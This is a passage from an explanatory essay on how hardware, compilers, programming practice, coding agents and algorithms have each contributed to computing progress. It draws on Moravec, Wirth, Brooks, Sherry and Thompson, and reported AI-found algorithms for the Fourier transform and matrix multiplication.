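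McCarthy was right that champion-level chess needed much less computation than Deep Blue used. According to Thompson and colleagues, a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, although its programmers developed it on much faster computers. McCarthy was less accurate about Go, which he thought required programs to divide the board into separate regions and analyze each one, as people do. Beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 took both new ideas and a great deal of hardware. AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to judge whole positions, and about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

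### Would more money for machines have helped?

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also printed readers' comments and his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer any researcher had. Hanson said that if the typical computer mattered, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, but if the best computer mattered, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast one before 1990.

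Moravec argued that only a few exceptional areas of AI had used powerful computers. Everything AI researchers had spent on computers over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Some groups had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

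As for firing people, Moravec estimated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still have had more computing power than before.

Moravec then worked out the trade-off. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a 100-MIPS workstation with full support costs the same. He also assumed that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain. The table shows what happens when fewer researchers share the same budget for machines.

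| Researchers | Yearly spending on each one's computer | Year when the computers are powerful enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

A hundredfold increase in spending on computers per researcher saves only six years, because doubling the spending achieves no more than waiting a year. Spending the saved salaries on computers too would gain at most another year.

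The table doesn't show whether the software would be ready. Moravec doubted that ten people could get it ready in 14 years, because discoveries depend partly on luck, and luck depends on how many people are trying. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on both people and machines. He added that if any number of people could work together without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of researchers.

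Moravec's paper rests on the claim that AI performance improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and several readers questioned it. Hanson observed that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to need so much computing power. They had instead chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on these to follow hardware. Wlodzislaw Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised the number of logical inferences its machines would make per second, and that little had come of it. Anders Sandberg asked how much algorithms matter, but Moravec did not address the question in his reply.

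Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware because evolution had produced intelligence through a limited amount of trial and error, and he thought engineers could do the same. He allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that under existing conditions computing power determined the rate of progress.

### Which argument fits the history?

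The budget argument doesn't fit the history of AI well. By the mid-1980s a researcher could have a $10,000 computer instead of a share in a machine worth millions, and many more people were working on AI. Yet by Moravec's account the field still stalled until its machines became faster. This is an imperfect test because funding was cut during the 1970s, so the money saved on machines didn't all go to programmers. But Moravec complained that AI had too little money for hardware, and in his model hardware accounts for half of all spending, far above the tenth that Boehm had forecast for 1985.

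The waiting argument is little stronger. Between 1960 and 1990, an AI researcher who waited for a new computer would usually have got a cheaper one that was no faster, so researchers had good reason to write efficient programs. Waiting made more sense as a policy for buying hardware. When a reader proposed a crash program to build human-level AI on a supercomputer, Moravec preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", since the crash program might bring it only a few years closer. Chess fits the waiting argument best, because its programmers did abandon methods that saved computation once they had fast machines. But they did so because their programs then won more games, not because they were relying on future machines.

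The argument that weak machines held back AI has the most support, particularly for vision and speech. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea that it was sufficient for sensing "preposterous", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

His own distinction counts against the claim that AI as a whole stood still. McCarthy noted that MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections, did better than medical students and practicing doctors within its narrow subject. Its main weakness was that it did not represent patients, doctors or death, and a faster computer would not have fixed that.

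## Has everyday software improved or got worse?

According to Moravec, AI researchers spent thirty years on machines that hardly got faster. Most other computer users saw their machines become hundreds of times faster, but many complained that their programs felt as slow as ever.

### Complaints about bloat

The best-known version of this complaint is *A Plea for Lean Software*, a 1995 article by Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal. Wirth recalled that around 1970 a text editor needed as little as 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 editors needed 100 times as much, though they still did the same basic job of inserting, deleting and moving text. The article is the source of Wirth's law, which Wirth credited to Martin Reiser, another computer scientist.

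Wirth blamed several habits of the software business and said that fast hardware hid their effects. Vendors added almost any feature that customers asked for, and every customer had to take all of them. The first product on the market usually beat a better one that arrived later, so programmers had no time to simplify their designs.

Wirth's figures don't support a literal reading of his law, which would mean that someone who buys a new computer and new software waits longer than before. The figures mostly describe memory rather than speed, and a hundredfold increase over 25 years is about 20 percent a year. By comparison, he reported that Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, or 47 percent a year. He offered the law "with a touch of humor", and it is probably best read that way.

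He had better evidence in Oberon, a complete system that he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote in three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. Oberon showed that much of the bulk in other systems was unnecessary for the jobs Wirth cared about. But its basic version worked only with text, and plenty of customers wanted pictures and icons. ds9a.nl's *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), dedicated to Wirth's memory, renews his complaint. It objects to 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs, each about 1,750 times the size of Oberon's core.

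Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, went further in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, and described a "reverse Moore's Law" in software. He thought a main cause was "brittleness", meaning that a small error can stop a whole program. Programmers are therefore reluctant to change old code that works, so they build around it. The larger a program gets, the more effort and computation go into reconciling pieces that different people wrote for different purposes.

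Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Indexing once took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight. However, the new laptop also held far more files. If it held 100 times as many and the job took eight hours, the program was indexing 12.5 times as many files an hour as before.

Lanier knew this, and gave two reasons for the slowdown besides brittleness. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data to and from disks. And for many programs, doubling the data more than doubles the work. The shop program that compared every customer with every other is an extreme case, because a list twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. A computer twice as fast could therefore handle a list only 41 percent longer in the same time. Lanier did not estimate how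 much of the slowdown came from brittleness, so his example can't show that brittleness cancels the gains from hardware.

### How much compilers have helped

Compilers allow a more exact test. A compiler can translate a program into machine instructions literally or optimize the result, for instance by moving a calculation out of a loop when the answer is the same every time. Better optimization, like a new processor, makes existing programs faster without anyone rewriting them.

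In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, suggested measuring the total progress in compiler optimization by comparing a program's running time with the optimizations switched off and with them on. He assumed that optimization makes programs about four times as fast and that researchers had been working on it for 36 years. That means speed had doubled every 18 years, or risen by about 4 percent a year. This estimate is called Proebsting's law, and its numbers were chosen to echo the 18 months people often quote for Moore's law.

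Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the experiment with two standard sets of test programs. With optimization, programs that mostly handle whole numbers, such as a compiler and a file compressor, ran 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs, which mostly handle decimals, ran 8.1 times as fast. Over the 45 years since 1955, that is a doubling about every 26 years for the first group and every 15 for the second. Scott put hardware progress at 60 percent a year, a doubling every year and a half.

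The experiment has two flaws. Even with optimization off, the compiler Scott used for the first group made some improvements, so his figure for that group is probably too low. For the scientific programs, he took the optimized times from the manufacturer but measured the unoptimized ones with a different compiler, so part of the 8.1 may come from the difference between compilers. The gap is so large that correcting either flaw would not eliminate it.

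Compilers, though, keep the programmer's method and only make it run more efficiently, so a compiler would not have added a step to sort the shop's customer list first. Proebsting's law therefore leaves out improvements in algorithms, which can be far larger.

### Where the hardware gains went

If processors became hundreds of times faster and compilers helped a little, something must have used up the extra speed. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, James Larus, a computer scientist at Microsoft, tried to trace where it went and concluded that it had mostly gone to things people wanted.

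The Windows print spooler, the program that prepares documents for the printer, still had much the same design in 2008 as in Windows 95. Larus asked why it wasn't 50 times faster, and a Microsoft developer, Oliver Foehr, estimated what had slowed it down. New functions, mainly for security and notifications, had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and additions to the printer drivers by another factor of 2. The image of a page had also grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had moved from black and white at 300 dots per inch to full color at 600. Pages looked much better but printed about as slowly as before. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the image, better print quality alone more than canceled the 50-fold gain.

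Constant checks that programs were using memory correctly added only about 4.5 percent to running time in Singularity, an experimental Microsoft operating system. These checks catch a common kind of error that attackers exploit.

Larus also measured how much computation it took to display the words "Hello World". In the language C++, a pop-up window took about 21 times as much computation as a plain line of text. Switching to C#, a newer language that makes programming easier and less error-prone, multiplied the computation by only 1.5 for the line of text and 2.2 for the window. In this test, displaying a window added far more computation than using the easier language did.

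Some of the hardware gains went to waste. In one IBM test program, converting a date from one format to another took 268 calls to other pieces of code. Larus noted that programmers tend to stop tuning a program once it runs acceptably, even though it may still use twice the resources it needs. He called his explanations hypotheses because nobody had systematically tracked how programs' use of resources changed over time. We therefore can't say how much of the hardware gains went to waste, but the print spooler example makes it hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

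### From six hours to under half a second

In "There's plenty of room at the Top", a 2020 article in *Science*, Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that as chips stop shrinking, gains will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. They measured how much speed an easily written program can leave unused, mainly by multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices (square tables of numbers). According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting the four-line Python calculation in C made it 47 times as fast, and full tuning made it 62,806 times as fast.

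Leiserson and his colleague Tao Schardl also teach the example at MIT, with slightly different running times. The times below come from Schardl's *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023).

| Version | Time in seconds | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 times |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 times |
| Reorder the loops | 177.68 | 6.5 times |
| Switch on the compiler's optimizations | 54.63 | 3.3 times |
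| Use all 18 processor cores | 3.04 | 18 times |
| Split the matrices into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 times |
| Let the compiler use vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 times |
| Write the vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 times |

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, explains why the steps work. Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, reads and works out each statement every time that statement runs. A C compiler translates the statements once, in advance.

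The order of the loops matters because a processor fetches numbers from memory in batches of neighbors. The original order used one number from each batch before moving to a number 4,096 places away, while the new order used the whole batch. Splitting the matrices into blocks also reduces how often the program must access memory. Computing 4,096 entries of the answer as a single row takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, but computing the same number of entries as a 64 by 64 block takes only about 528,000. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

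Altogether the program became about 53,000 times as fast, equal to about 31 years of doubling every two years. Every version does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, so the software didn't improve at all when measured by compute. The programmers only made better use of the machine. The Python version ran at less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's theoretical speed, and the last version ran at 42 percent. On this machine, the last version could be made at most 2.4 times as fast, so this kind of gain can't continue as a trend.

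Anyone who multiplies large matrices can call a ready-made library from Intel, which took 0.41 seconds in the same test, so few people who need the speed still wait six hours. In an interview with MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Leiserson warned that most applications wouldn't see such a large improvement. Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson also cautioned in IEEE Spectrum that speed-ups may be "sporadic, uneven, and unpredictable", and that a company may have to pay for the work before knowing what it will gain.

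It can also make sense to leave a program slow. Suppose a computer costs $2 an hour and a programmer costs $100. The six-hour Python run costs about $12, while a week of tuning costs $4,000 and would take about 340 runs to pay for itself. For Boehm, whose computer cost 300 times as much per hour as he did, it would have made sense to start tuning immediately.

In his lecture, Schardl also reports how the programs ran on a newer machine with 5.5 times the theoretical speed. The version with hand-written vector instructions ran about three times as fast as on the old one, but the version that only split the matrices into blocks ran just 1.2 times as fast. For most of the period Wirth and Larus described, a new processor sped up old programs without any help from programmers. But much of the speed of newer chips comes from extra cores and wider vector instructions, and programs that don't use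 these gain little from them.

### Brooks's argument about programming

Proebsting thought his law might mean that researchers should work on making programmers more productive instead of making programs faster, according to *On Proebsting's Law* (2022). The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) repeats a companion rule of thumb that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. That would be 12 percent a year, which is three times the rate for compilers but far slower than Moore's law.

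Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, had already explained in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) why he thought programming could never keep up with hardware. He divided programming into essential and accidental work. Essential work is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental work is everything that comes from the tools, such as expressing the design in a programming language or waiting for a machine.

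Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had removed accidental work. High-level languages had made programmers at least five times as productive. Time-sharing, which let many people use a computer at once, spared them long waits for results. Each advance had a natural limit. For example, once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people no longer notice the delay, so a faster response doesn't help them.

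The limit on all such advances together follows from simple arithmetic. The time a project takes is the sum of the times for its tasks. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of the total, then removing all of it speeds up the project by a factor of

*1 / (1 − a)*

If 60 days of a 100-day project are accidental work, removing all of it leaves 40 days, a 2.5-fold gain. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes up at least 90 percent of the time. Doubling every two years for a decade would be a 32-fold gain, which requires 97 percent. Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time, so he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years.

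Hardware makers had faced no such limit. By Brooks's figures, computers had become a million times better value in 30 years, doubling every 18 months. He pointed out that hardware was the exception, since no other technology had ever improved so fast. A chip also contains many copies of the same part, so a better way of making that part improves the whole chip. Programmers merge parts of a program that are alike, so the parts that remain are all different. Much of a program is also arbitrary. Payroll software, for example, has to follow whatever tax rules apply and work with whatever older systems are already in place.

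The argument depends on how much of the work is essential, and Brooks gave no measurements. He also acknowledged an exception, since a company can avoid even the essential work by buying an existing program. He reckoned that selling *n* copies effectively multiplies the developers' productivity by *n*. By that measure, selling a million copies raises their productivity by as much as hardware improved in 30 years.

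Cheap hardware encouraged this. Brooks wrote that in 1960 someone who had paid $2 million for a computer felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 office machine did not feel able to spend that much, and changed the company's payroll procedures to suit a standard package. The falling price of hardware therefore made buyers less willing to pay for custom programs and created a mass market for standard ones, which helped software in a different way from the one the budget argument supposes.

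### Coding agents

Brooks doubted that artificial intelligence would bring the tenfold gain. He wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it". He was thinking mainly of expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, are a much harder test for his argument.

In February 2026, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described a software product that a team at OpenAI had built in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation, while people directed the work. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, which is almost exactly the improvement that Brooks had thought no single development would bring.

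No second team built the same product by hand, so the comparison rests on the engineers' judgment, and programmers can misjudge this badly. In early 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a controlled trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still good reason to distrust estimates like OpenAI's.

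Records of finished work avoid relying on programmers' memories. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change. The very-high-effort days mentioned earlier are those with at least 24 hours' worth of such work, and their share did not rise steadily:

| Quarter | Working days in the sample | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
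|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first quarter's 2 percent represents only two days of work, so the later quarters are a better guide. They show a sharp acceleration at the start of 2026. Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have done much of the work on those days. But for the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Even in the latest quarter, the contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work on three-quarters of days, so a tenfold gain was far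 from usual.

Other programmers have seen similar bursts. In *datasette code-frequency chart on GitHub*, Willison (2026) looked for the effect of coding agents on his own open-source project. The busiest week of 2026 added 37,022 lines, more than twice the late-2025 peak. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as the shop's program showed.

This evidence weakens the reasoning behind Brooks's prediction, though it can't refute the prediction, which covered only the ten years after 1986. Brooks assumed that tools could take over only the accidental work and that people would always have to do the essential work. An agent that chooses a program's structure and changes the design when tests fail does some of the essential work. His formula then no longer sets a fixed limit, because the remaining time depends on how many decisions people keep for themselves. At OpenAI, people still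 decided what to build, which Brooks considered the hardest part of the job.

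## How fast have algorithms for well-defined problems improved?

Sorting a list, factoring a number and finding the cheapest production plan are problems with clearly defined correct answers. We can therefore measure progress in algorithms, the step-by-step methods for finding those answers, by how much less computation newer ones need.

### From 82 years to one minute

The most famous example comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan when costs and limits rise in proportion to the quantities involved. A factory might use it to find the most profitable mix of products its machines and workers can make. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers, describes one such production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly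 43 million times. Martin Grötschel, the optimization expert who made the comparison, attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

Over those 15 years, the thousandfold gain in processor speed amounted to about 10 doublings, or one every 18 months. The algorithms' 43,000-fold gain amounted to 15.4 doublings, or one about every 12 months. But this is a single problem, and measurements at two dates can't show whether the algorithms improved steadily or in one jump.

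Commercial solvers, the programs companies buy for this work, offer better evidence because researchers can run successive releases on the same computer. Much of the evidence concerns mixed-integer programming, a harder kind of problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that these solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on equal hardware, a doubling every 15 months. The gains came from many separate ideas, including simplifying a problem before starting on it, finding good solutions quickly by rules of thumb, and adding limits that rule out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number ones.

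*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reviews 21 years of such records and finds that the gains were steady and faster than Moore's law. It also notes that the benchmark was designed by the head of Gurobi, a company that sells one of the solvers, who had an incentive to show large gains. But the tests stopped after a maximum time, which understated the gains by making the slow early solvers look faster than they were. The larger problem is that this was the fastest measured progress the paper found in any related field, so it is a poor guide to what is typical.

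Progress has also been slower since. In 2022 Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from 2020 with solvers from about 2001. They estimated that better algorithms had made linear programming about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. That is a doubling every 6 years for linear programming, every 3.4 years for mixed-integer programming and every 4.4 years for hardware. These averages understate the progress because they leave out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish in a reasonable time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that mixed-integer programming has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including hardware gains. Even a millionfold gain in 20 years is one doubling a year, which is slower than the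 doubling every 7 months for Grötschel's problem.

### Six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at how other fields compared, using whatever records Grace could find. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Some tests had used the same hardware throughout, so they showed the gain from software directly. For the rest, she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement.

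| Field | Rate of progress | Hardware's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT competitions) | 5–15% faster a year | none, same hardware |
| Chess | 50 rating points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | one rank a year for three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Factoring | record grew 5.5 digits a year for two decades | unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | twice as fast each year | none, same hardware |

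The sixth field (counting chess and Go as one) was machine learning, where gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply. Percentages can be misleading here because, as Grace pointed out, one more point of accuracy probably makes a translation program much more useful at 90 percent than at 30.

Overall, she found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Robin Hanson, who saw an early draft, suggested that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates because better hardware lets people explore more algorithms.

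Grace warned that people tend to notice and write about the fields that improve fastest. She put more trust in competitions, whose organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. The timing of that choice seems to matter a lot. Competition SAT solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, doubling in speed every 5 to 14 years, while surveys that chose their SAT problems afterwards showed much faster progress. Even the competition figures may be too high, since the organizers publish the problems and later reuse some of them, so programmers can tune their solvers to them.

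### New programs on old machines

When programs and machines improve together, estimating how much of the speedup came from hardware involves a lot of guesswork. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) instead ran new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one.

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations, so a solver has to rule out most of them without trying them. Early solvers chose values one at a time and backed up when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, solvers began to identify which choices had caused the contradiction and add a condition forbidding that combination, which keeps them from trying it again elsewhere in the search.

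The test allowed 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The old computer had a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor, and the new one had a 2.6-gigahertz Xeon. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
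| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers solved an average of 80 on the new one, so better algorithms helped slightly more than better hardware. Compared with old solvers on the old computer, the new computer alone added 27 problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but both together added 138. About half of the improvement therefore appeared only when new solvers ran on the new computer, and we can't credit it to either one alone. The exact numbers depend on how many problems of each difficulty the test contained.

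Some choices in the experiment also affected the result. Developers had widely used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which favors the newer ones. Each solver used only one processor core, so the experiment didn't measure everything a modern computer can do. All six solvers already learned from contradictions, however, so the experiment leaves out the gain from that idea. Fichte and colleagues could test only the old solvers they could still find and run, a search they compared to "digging through a burnt library". They cautioned that the results might not hold for other solvers or problems.

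### Which level of chess?

In chess, how much hardware and software each contributed to progress depends on the level of play. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. By a rough estimate, a program with the methods of Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could have won with about a fiftieth of Fritz's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so for a 1995 level of play, hardware improved more than software did.

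Software looks far more important for a 2015 level of play, because the methods of 1995 could hardly reach that level on any realistic computer. Suppose an old program needs 1 unit of computing power to play at the 1995 level and 50 million units to play at the 2015 level, while a new program needs 1/50 of a unit and 50 units. Switching programs then cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 50 at the lower level and a factor of a million at the higher one, so the compute-equivalent gain between the same two programs depends on the level of play.

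Measuring at the old level shows how much less computation an old task now needs, and the new level shows whether yesterday's methods could have produced today's results. Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half doesn't exactly measure either, because it follows the best programs of each year as they improved.

### A survey of 113 problems

All of these examples come from fields that somebody had a reason to single out. To find a fairer sample, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each containing different methods for solving the same problem exactly. Sorting by comparison, for example, is a family with 18 members.

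They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the *time complexity*, meaning how fast the number of steps grows in the worst case as the problem size, *n*, increases. By this strict standard, the average family had seen only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. Many of the improvements were enormous, though. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a way to build the most efficient search tree in about *n*³ steps, whereas the number of steps in the obvious method grows exponentially. Later that year, Hu and Tucker reduced Knuth's *n*³ to about *n* log *n*.

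Just under half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, even for large problems. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because someone had replaced an exponential-time method. For the rest, the rate of improvement depended heavily on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with a standard test of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

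| Problem size | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. The yearly rates for algorithms are also long-run averages, so they don't describe a steady trend like Moore's law. Hardware improved a little every year, while a typical algorithm improved in one or two large jumps decades apart.

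The jumps have also become rarer. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been the best possible, that the easy discoveries may have run out, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which the survey excludes.

### Why size matters so much

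Suppose one method takes *n*² steps and a better one takes *n* log₂ *n*, and both run on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The last column shows how long hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take to deliver the same gain.

| Items | *n*² | *n* log₂ *n* | Gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 0.00001 seconds | 100 times | 13 years |
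| 1 million | 17 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 50,000 times | 31 years |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 30 seconds | 33 million times | 50 years |

If this is a field's only discovery in 50 years, its algorithms improve by an average of 10 percent a year for a thousand items, 24 percent for a million and 41 percent for a billion. The survey's rates rise with problem size for the same reason.

The comparison assumes that a step takes the same time in both methods. If each step of the better method takes 200 times as long, the old method is faster for lists of up to about 2,200 items. Time complexity ignores such constant factors. Sherry and Thompson counted the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of their families and found that constants had not generally grown. They acknowledged that the most complicated algorithms, whose steps are the hardest to count, may have the largest constants.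 For example, they knew of no working program that used the record-setting methods for multiplying large matrices that began with Coppersmith and Winograd in 1990.

Time complexity can also miss practical progress in linear programming. The *ellipsoid method* guarantees an answer in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made it run well in practice. Solvers got their impressive results from new versions of the *dual simplex algorithm*, which offers no such guarantee. By the survey's standard, the ellipsoid method is a great advance, while much of what made commercial solvers faster doesn't count.

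### How far can an algorithm improve?

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an algorithm can't get any better, whereas hardware makers can only guess how far their technology will go. Such a proof establishes a *lower bound*, a number of steps that no method can beat.

The proof for sorting is short. A list of *n* names can start in any of *n*! orders, where *n*! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*. A comparison of two names has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Sorting therefore takes at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, which is close to *n* log₂ *n* for long lists. For a million names, no method can guarantee fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so its worst case can be improved by at most about 2.5 percent.

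For most problems, mathematicians had no such proof and relied on assumptions instead. One was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds roughly that the number of steps needed to solve the hardest SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. That doesn't make hard SAT problems easy, since the number of steps can grow more slowly than exponentially and still soon become too large to carry out.

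### The Fourier transform and multiplication

AI systems overturned several other assumptions about limits that autumn. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, takes about *n*² steps to calculate directly for *n* samples. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps, and few people expected anything better.

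On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method for computing the Fourier transform in about *n* × (log *n*)^(1 − ε) steps. Cook (2026) gives ε as 10⁻¹³ in *Faster Fourier Transform*. For a million samples, that saves about three steps in every ten trillion, even if the new method adds no overhead. Halving the number of steps would require a signal so long that the number of digits in its length would itself be a number with about three trillion digits. Cook saw no immediate practical value in the result, but thought the small improvement might lead to larger ones.

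It grew within seven weeks. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the minimum is about *n* × √(log *n*) in a model that counts only additions and multiplications by constants. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the new method processes many signals together. It predicts almost all of the results with a fairly simple formula, then corrects the few exceptions. The matching lower bound rules out any substantially better method in this model. Earlier lower bounds applied only to restricted calculations, such as those that never multiply by a constant larger than one.

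The practical gain is still small. For a million samples, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the number of steps can fall by a factor of at most four or five, before counting any overhead. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which the model does not include.

The October release also broke the *n* log *n* barrier for multiplying whole numbers. Multiplying 1234 by 5678 by hand takes 16 products of single digits, which add up to seven column totals: 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying turns these into the answer, 7,006,652. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each this way would take a trillion such products. Fast methods avoid most of them by applying a Fourier transform to each list of digits, multiplying the two results item by item, and transforming back to get the column totals.

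Vitalik Buterin's *What AI math is like* (2026) explains how the new method speeds up the transforms. The method uses a list whose length is a product of different prime numbers, such as 15 = 3 × 5, and arranges it in a grid with one dimension for each prime. It then does the transforms along all the dimensions in parallel, which produces huge batches of a simpler operation called a Walsh transform. Sharing work within a batch lets it do each Walsh transform with slightly less computation.

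This saves anything only if the grid has many dimensions and the batches are enormous. A ten-dimensional grid needs at least 6.5 billion numbers, the product of the first ten primes. Computer scientists call such algorithms *galactic* because they are faster only on problems far larger than anyone will ever have. Buterin thinks that most of the recent AI-generated algorithms are galactic.

Matrix multiplication algorithms have improved similarly. The usual method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. In November OpenAI proved that it can't go any lower. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent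 was 2. Experts had therefore expected more progress on matrix multiplication than was possible, although they had expected too little on the Fourier transform.

For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in Leiserson's example, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps by a factor of 512 if the constants were equal. The practical benefit depends on those constants, which have kept earlier record-setting algorithms out of use.

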